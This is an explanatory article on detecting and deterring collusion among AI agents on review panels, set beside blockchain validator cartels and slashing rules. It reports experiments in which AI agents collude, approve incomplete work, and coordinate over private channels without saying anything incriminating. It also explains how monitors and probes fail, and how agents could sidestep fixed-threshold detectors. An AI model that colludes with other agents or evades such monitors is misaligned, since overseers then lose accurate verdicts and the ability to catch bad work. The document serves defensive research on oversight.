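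Shortening agents' memory may be enough to stop collusion in some models. In a trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories and no further reward, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Agents that remembered five colluded in 24% of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that. Agents with full memories continued to collude at a rate of 72% throughout.

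Repairing the message channel so that agents could send complete logs also worked almost perfectly, and it required no memory wipe or monitor to catch the colluders.

#### How far the results reach

The experiment was limited to pairs rather than panels and to one main type of task. It included only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, which may make collusion look more persistent than it usually is. It tested replacement with a different model only while the reward continued.

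The impossible rule particularly affects the replacement results. A newcomer could see that it had not received the complete log, so it had an unusually clear reason to reject. In most panels, a new member would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, and might follow its colleagues instead. But obeying the rule had such bad consequences that collusion probably returned faster than it would under a sensible rule.

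Cahyono also tested replacement in simulated markets, where fresh agents had no such clear rule to follow. In one auction, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and copied the existing price. Prices in most of these sessions were not collusive from the start, so this was not a proper test, but it does show that agents can recover a habit from a shared record after losing their memories.

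The colluders' misconduct was also fairly narrow, in that they had become careless about evidence but did not protect each other. In another trial with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether their partner had sent the complete log and warned that the partner would lose points if they honestly answered "no". None of the colluding agents' 60 answers was a lie. When partners admitted that their work might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, colluders accepted bad work in only 2 of 27 cases.

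### What rotation must change

If panel members keep memories between cases, a developer who detects collusion should replace the whole panel at once or wipe every member's memory, including any notes, messages and past verdicts the members can look up. Replacing one member at a time keeps more experience on the panel, but each newcomer joins colleagues who already approve too easily. The developer could write a short, checked summary of what the new panel needs to know, although Cahyono's partial deletions suggest that even a little of the old record may sustain collusion.

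The models in a panel like Cohere's judge each answer separately, so they have no memory of earlier answers for rotation to erase. Rotation can still make it harder for an outsider to exploit one model's blind spot, if the replacements have different weaknesses.

Operators' memories can't be erased, so rotation has to work by changing which operators serve together. This requires a large pool and secret assignments, and it fails if operators can identify each other and pay each other in cash for colluding.

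The incentive matters for every kind of panel, and a developer should correct it before changing the members. With the reward still in place, two new agents from different models began colluding within five episodes in 38 of 90 runs, so rotating members every few episodes would have been too slow to prevent it. Changing the reward alone did not stop collusion that had already begun. A panel that has colluded therefore needs both a better incentive and a fresh start, unless it colluded because a rule was impossible to follow and the developer can fix that rule.

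## Detecting and punishing collusion

A developer can replace a colluding panel only after noticing the collusion. Evidence may come from how members vote, from what else they say and do, or, if they are AI models, from their internal activity. Punishing members requires stronger evidence than suspecting them does, and it requires someone they cannot outvote.

### Blocs in the voting record

Searching for near-cliques on EOS meant looking for accounts that voted for each other. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead develops a measure for accounts that vote alike, and applies it to DAOs, whose members use coins to vote on matters such as spending from a shared treasury.

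Voting-bloc entropy treats holders who want the same outcomes as a single voter. Nobody can observe what holders want, so the researchers infer it from votes on ten consecutive proposals. A standard clustering method, K-means, sorts the holders into three groups, so that those in the same group voted or abstained as similarly as possible. If the group with the most coins holds a share b of the total, the simplest version of the measure is

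−log₂ b.

The result is 0 if one group holds every coin, 1 if the largest group holds half, and about 1.58 if three groups hold a third each. Splitting one owner's coins among many accounts that all vote the same way does not change the result, although counting accounts would make power look more spread out.

Fábrega and colleagues measured 34 DAOs and printed results for seven. Among those seven, the average score ranged from 0.54 for Aave, which corresponds to a largest bloc with roughly 69% of the coins, to 0.99 for Optimism, which corresponds to roughly 50%. A low score may reflect apathy rather than a cartel, because the largest bloc can consist of people who never vote. Average participation was 0.7% at Aave and 20% at Optimism.

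The researchers tested the measure on another DAO, Uniswap, which votes on proposals twice. The first, informal round is meant to build agreement, so voters should be more united in the second. As expected, the average score fell from 0.78 to 0.66, equivalent to the largest bloc growing from about 58% to 63%. Measures based only on how many coins each account holds would not have shown this change.

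The same test shows a weakness of the score. Uniswap's voters had presumably come to agree through open discussion, and the score cannot distinguish that from a secret deal. Good members of an AI panel should also agree most of the time, because they are right. A developer could apply the score only to verdicts that later proved wrong, where honest members have less reason to agree, but models with a shared blind spot would still vote as a bloc.

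### When words and actions disagree

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in both the conversations and the actions of AI agents. Teams of agents divide up work, such as software tasks or hospital patients, to maximise a joint score. They discuss the work on a shared channel before each one acts. In one condition, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. In another, they also told the two to maximise their own combined reward.

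An AI judge, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The measure based on actions starts with each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have earned given everyone else's choices, minus what it did earn. The pair's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

The researchers compared both measures with those for the same teams without a private channel.

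| Condition | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction to favour each other | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row suggests that many models colluded without saying anything incriminating, which Nakamura and colleagues call hidden collusion. However, they counted any gain, however small, and chance alone would produce one in about half of the models. Across all 19 models, the average gain was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real effect. The evidence is stronger that the private channel changed what the agents said, because the judge's score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

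Some models may still have gained from the private channel. Across 50 paired runs with GPT-4.1-mini, it raised the advantage by 2.18 on average, but the researchers had chosen that model for extra runs because it had already shown a large effect.

In the reverse case, some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that gained them nothing, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In one test, colluding Kimi-K2 agents gained little even when they could choose their tasks first. A judge that reads only the conversation would overstate the damage in such a case.

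The judge can also mistake ordinary planning for collusion. In one private message, an agent that had not been instructed to collude told its partner which task it was claiming and suggested that they avoid duplicates. On 36 conversations, the judge agreed with human raters about as well as another person did, but people may also find it difficult to tell planning from collusion.

Exposing private messages reduced collusion. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, an AI monitor read the private channel and reported suspicious exchanges on the public one. The colluding pair's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, so it would probably have exposed honest pairs too.

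### What detectors read inside a model

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity as the model writes. In earlier research, probes seemed to catch collusion almost perfectly. Rose and colleagues trained one for their benchmark, NARCBench, to separate colluding agents from honest ones, while the detector AcMAS flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that such detectors mostly detect that an agent has been told to collude, whether or not it does.

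In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds, then vote between the option that the evidence supports and a target option. In the collusive discussions, one or more agents have secret instructions to steer the group towards the target. If there are several, they also share a private channel. Mohsin and Rahman say their benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions, but their main comparison alone uses 2,900, including 1,000 attempts at collusion.

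A detector gives each discussion a suspicion score. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive discussion scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent discussions that score above the threshold for an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector misses more collusion.

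The table gives results from before the vote.

| Detector | AUROC | Attempts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 0.78 | 6% |
| AI judge reading the public discussion (the better of two) | 0.67 | 25% |
| Probe also trained on agents that refused to collude | 0.99 | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 0.91 | 45% |

AUROC can be a poor guide to how useful a detector will be. The AI judge has a lower AUROC than the first probe but catches four times as many attempts at the same false-alarm rate. If collusion were rare, even the best detector in the table would raise mostly false alarms. For example, if one discussion in 1,000 were collusive, a detector that caught 86% of attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 12 false alarms for every attempt it caught.

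#### Why scoring after the vote inflates the results

Mohsin and Rahman count a collusion attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the target, which honest agents rarely do. A rule that flags any discussion containing a vote for the target therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.990 on successful attempts. The rule detects these votes rather than any coordination, so it catches nothing before the vote. The AI judges' AUROC also fell, from 0.97 to 0.67, when they had to decide before the vote.

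In a second task, agents reviewed flawed code, and honest groups sometimes approved it too. The same rule caught only 15% of collusion in this task at a 1% false-alarm rate. Most AI panels are probably closer to this case, because honest reviewers do approve bad work. A bad verdict is a good reason to investigate a panel, but it doesn't show that the members colluded.

#### The instruction and the decision

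Mohsin and Rahman separated being told to collude from deciding to collude by adding agents that received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying that the agents had declined. The NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

A probe trained with refusers among its innocent examples separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The researchers then removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed and scored the same replies again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less in the code-review task and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The fall may have occurred partly because the probe's training data included no discussions with the instruction removed. But the probe also flagged 59% of the discussions in which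 the colluders had received the instruction and never acted on it.

Another probe was trained on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. With the instruction removed, this probe still had an AUROC of 0.73, so the decision seems to leave some trace. But at a 1% false-alarm rate it missed more than half of all attempts, and training it on more examples did not help.

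A probe that recognises instructions could be useful against outside capture, such as when an attacker slips a secret order into a model's input. Text monitors often have little evidence in such cases. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, and the best reader of the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts.

Probes look less promising for collusion that arises from bad incentives. On published records from Shi and colleagues' game, the instruction-reading probe did no better than chance (0.50). A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Probes also require access to each model's internal activity, which rules them out for a panel of closed models from several companies.

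### What slashing can punish

Slashing destroys or confiscates part of a member's stake, so it needs evidence that nobody can reasonably dispute. The standard offence is signing two conflicting blocks. Both blocks carry the offender's digital signature, so software can verify the offence without evidence of motive.

Lisk let anyone on the network have a delegate punished for producing contradictory blocks. Gagnebin, who made the case for Lisk's voting reform, also wrote the penalty proposal, LIP 0024, listed in Lisk's index as *Punish BFT violations*. BFT (Byzantine fault tolerance) means that a system can reach agreement even if some members misbehave. Lisk warned delegates never to produce blocks from two computers at once, since even an honest delegate could produce contradictory blocks that way.

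Lisk's coalitions broke no rule about producing blocks. Their members could trade votes and pay supporters while still producing exactly one valid block per turn. According to Cosmos, another proof-of-stake network, proving misbehaviour means showing that a computer deviated from a prescribed algorithm. No algorithm prescribes whom coin holders should support, so a traded vote is as valid as any other.

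Some chains infer collusion from the number of members who break a rule together. Edgeware, a blockchain with rules similar to Polkadot's, sets the share of stake that offenders lose for signing conflicting messages at

min((3x/n)², 1),

where x is the number of offenders and n the number of validators. With 100 validators, a lone offender loses 0.09%, each of ten loses 9%, and each of 34 loses everything. Ethereum also punishes isolated offences lightly and simultaneous ones severely, as eth2book's *Slashing* explains.

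This approach can punish honest validators as if they had colluded, because a bug in widely used software could make many of them break the same rule at once. Parity, which develops Polkadot's software, proposed a penalty of up to 100% for offences that show "large levels of collusion among validators", but promised refunds for some lesser offences if a software bug proved to be the cause. Larger penalties for simultaneous mistakes would be especially unfair on an AI panel, since similar models often make the same mistakes.

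#### Penalties for voters

Polkadot also punishes nominators, the coin holders who back a validator, when that validator is slashed. According to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*, the validator and its nominators lose between 0.01% and 100% of their stake, depending on the offence. Polkadot's *What Does it Mean to “Get Slashed”?* gives this as a reason for nominators to check validators before choosing them.

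The rule gives small holders something to lose, much like Buterin's proposal to make voters liable for decisions they support. A nominator who picks a careless validator because it pays generously risks their own coins, but one who sells support to a competent cartel loses nothing unless its members commit a slashable offence.

The EOS constitution, which holders never ratified, banned buying votes, but it is unclear whether anyone ever enforced the ban. Enforcing it against Huobi would have required proof of the alleged payments, which might not have appeared on the public ledger.

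### When the cartel controls the punishment

A committee that votes on penalties cannot punish a cartel large enough to block the vote, even with proof of collusion. Seven producers could block a vote on EOS, and four elected witnesses could on Steem. On a panel of five that needs four approvals to expel a member, two colluders can protect each other. Barring the accused from voting would not help, because the other colluder could still withhold the fourth approval.

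A large enough cartel can also use penalties against its opponents. The witnesses who took over Steem seized coins from some of their predecessors, who had earlier frozen the coins of the company that Sun bought. Neither action required proof that the owner had broken a protocol rule.

Automatic slashing avoids a vote on each case, but someone still has to put the evidence into a block. Ethereum pays block proposers to do so, so one honest proposer may be enough if the other validators accept the block. Hackfeld (2019) proved in *A lightweight BFT consensus protocol for blockchains* that the protocol behind Lisk's later system is safe if fewer than a third of validators misbehave. Above that limit, the validators expected to process a penalty may include the offenders and enough allies to stop it.

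Colluders could also escape punishment through human review. Blockdaemon, a company that runs validators, says Polkadot allows 27 days for a governance proposal to reverse a slash. The delay protects honest validators from slashes caused by software errors, but a group with enough votes could use it to pardon its own members.

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* describes an ideal protocol that would make attacks extremely expensive without harming honest participants, for example by confiscating the attacker's resources. Once a cartel controls the process for punishing attackers, honest users may have to leave instead, as Steem's did when they moved to Hive. An AI panel can avoid this problem more easily if its members have no say in penalties.

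### A written prohibition and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested outside enforcement on AI agents in a simulated Cournot market, where two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Higher total output of a good lowers its price, so the firms can profit by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different good. The agents could see past results and keep notes but could not message each other.

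The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their written instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one good. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended a firm from the market. Firms could also earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competitive behaviour.

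Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing the degree of market division between the firms to the degree that theory predicts for competing firms.

| Result | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
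| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement reduced the average rating for all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms the rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion.

The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Its success may be partly limited to the kinds of market pattern it penalized, because the researchers used the same kinds of pattern to rate collusion. Agents could have learned to avoid those patterns while cooperating in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

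The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the fines, because agents under the enforced rule received a notice every round about their status and how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. Cahyono's agents responded much more to a penalty when a message explained it, so the notices may explain part of the difference here too.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for a penalty to deter collusion:

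pS ≥ G,

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and G is the extra profit from colluding. This leaves out false alarms. If honest members also face a chance f of a penalty, colluding adds only p − f to their risk, so the condition becomes

(p − f)S ≥ G.

Suppose an operator on an AI panel could gain $20 by colluding on a batch of work. With a detector that catches 45% of collusion and has a 1% false-alarm rate, a penalty of about $45 would deter collusion. A detector with the same false-alarm rate that catches only 5% would require a penalty of $500, and honest operators would lose an average of $5 per batch to false alarms. If the detector flags honest and colluding members equally often, no penalty will deter collusion.

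### What an AI panel needs

The developer needs a record of every verdict, showing who gave it, when, and what evidence they had received. Members should submit their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and they should not be able to edit the record afterwards. If verdicts are signed, the developer could prove some breaches, such as an operator giving different people different verdicts on the same case, as clearly as two conflicting blocks signed by the same validator prove a breach on a blockchain. A rule against approving work before receiving the complete log would be similarly easy to check, but a general duty to review carefully would be harder to enforce this way.

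The record is much more informative if some cases have known answers. A developer can mix deliberately faulty outputs into the normal work and count how often two members both approve them. Testing fresh copies of the same models shows how often this happens just because the models are alike. Suppose two fresh copies both approve about 5.5% of faulty outputs, while the serving pair both approve 15 out of 100. If the models' similarity were the only cause, the chance of a result that high would be less than one in 1,000.

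That would justify an investigation, although the serving pair might have picked up a bad habit without colluding. The test could also miss operators who collude selectively. If two operators approve bad work only for one client who pays them, they will catch every faulty output that seems to come from anyone else. The planted cases therefore need to look as if they come from the people with the most reason to corrupt the panel.

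A person or body outside the panel should investigate and decide on penalties. The investigator should not earn more when the panel approves more, and should be able to suspend every member at once. The developer can usually fill this role, but not if the panel is checking the developer's own systems. Another AI model could help search the records, but if it resembles the panel's members, it may accept the same bad outputs.

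Penalties also work only on members with something to lose. An operator can put down a deposit or risk losing future fees, and a deposit works better against someone who plans to cheat once and leave. A model has no money of its own. The market agents responded to simulated fines because they were instructed to maximise profit and could see the effects of earlier choices. Neither a fine nor the threat of replacement would deter a model that judges each case separately and has no memory of the others, though the developer can still retrain or replace it.
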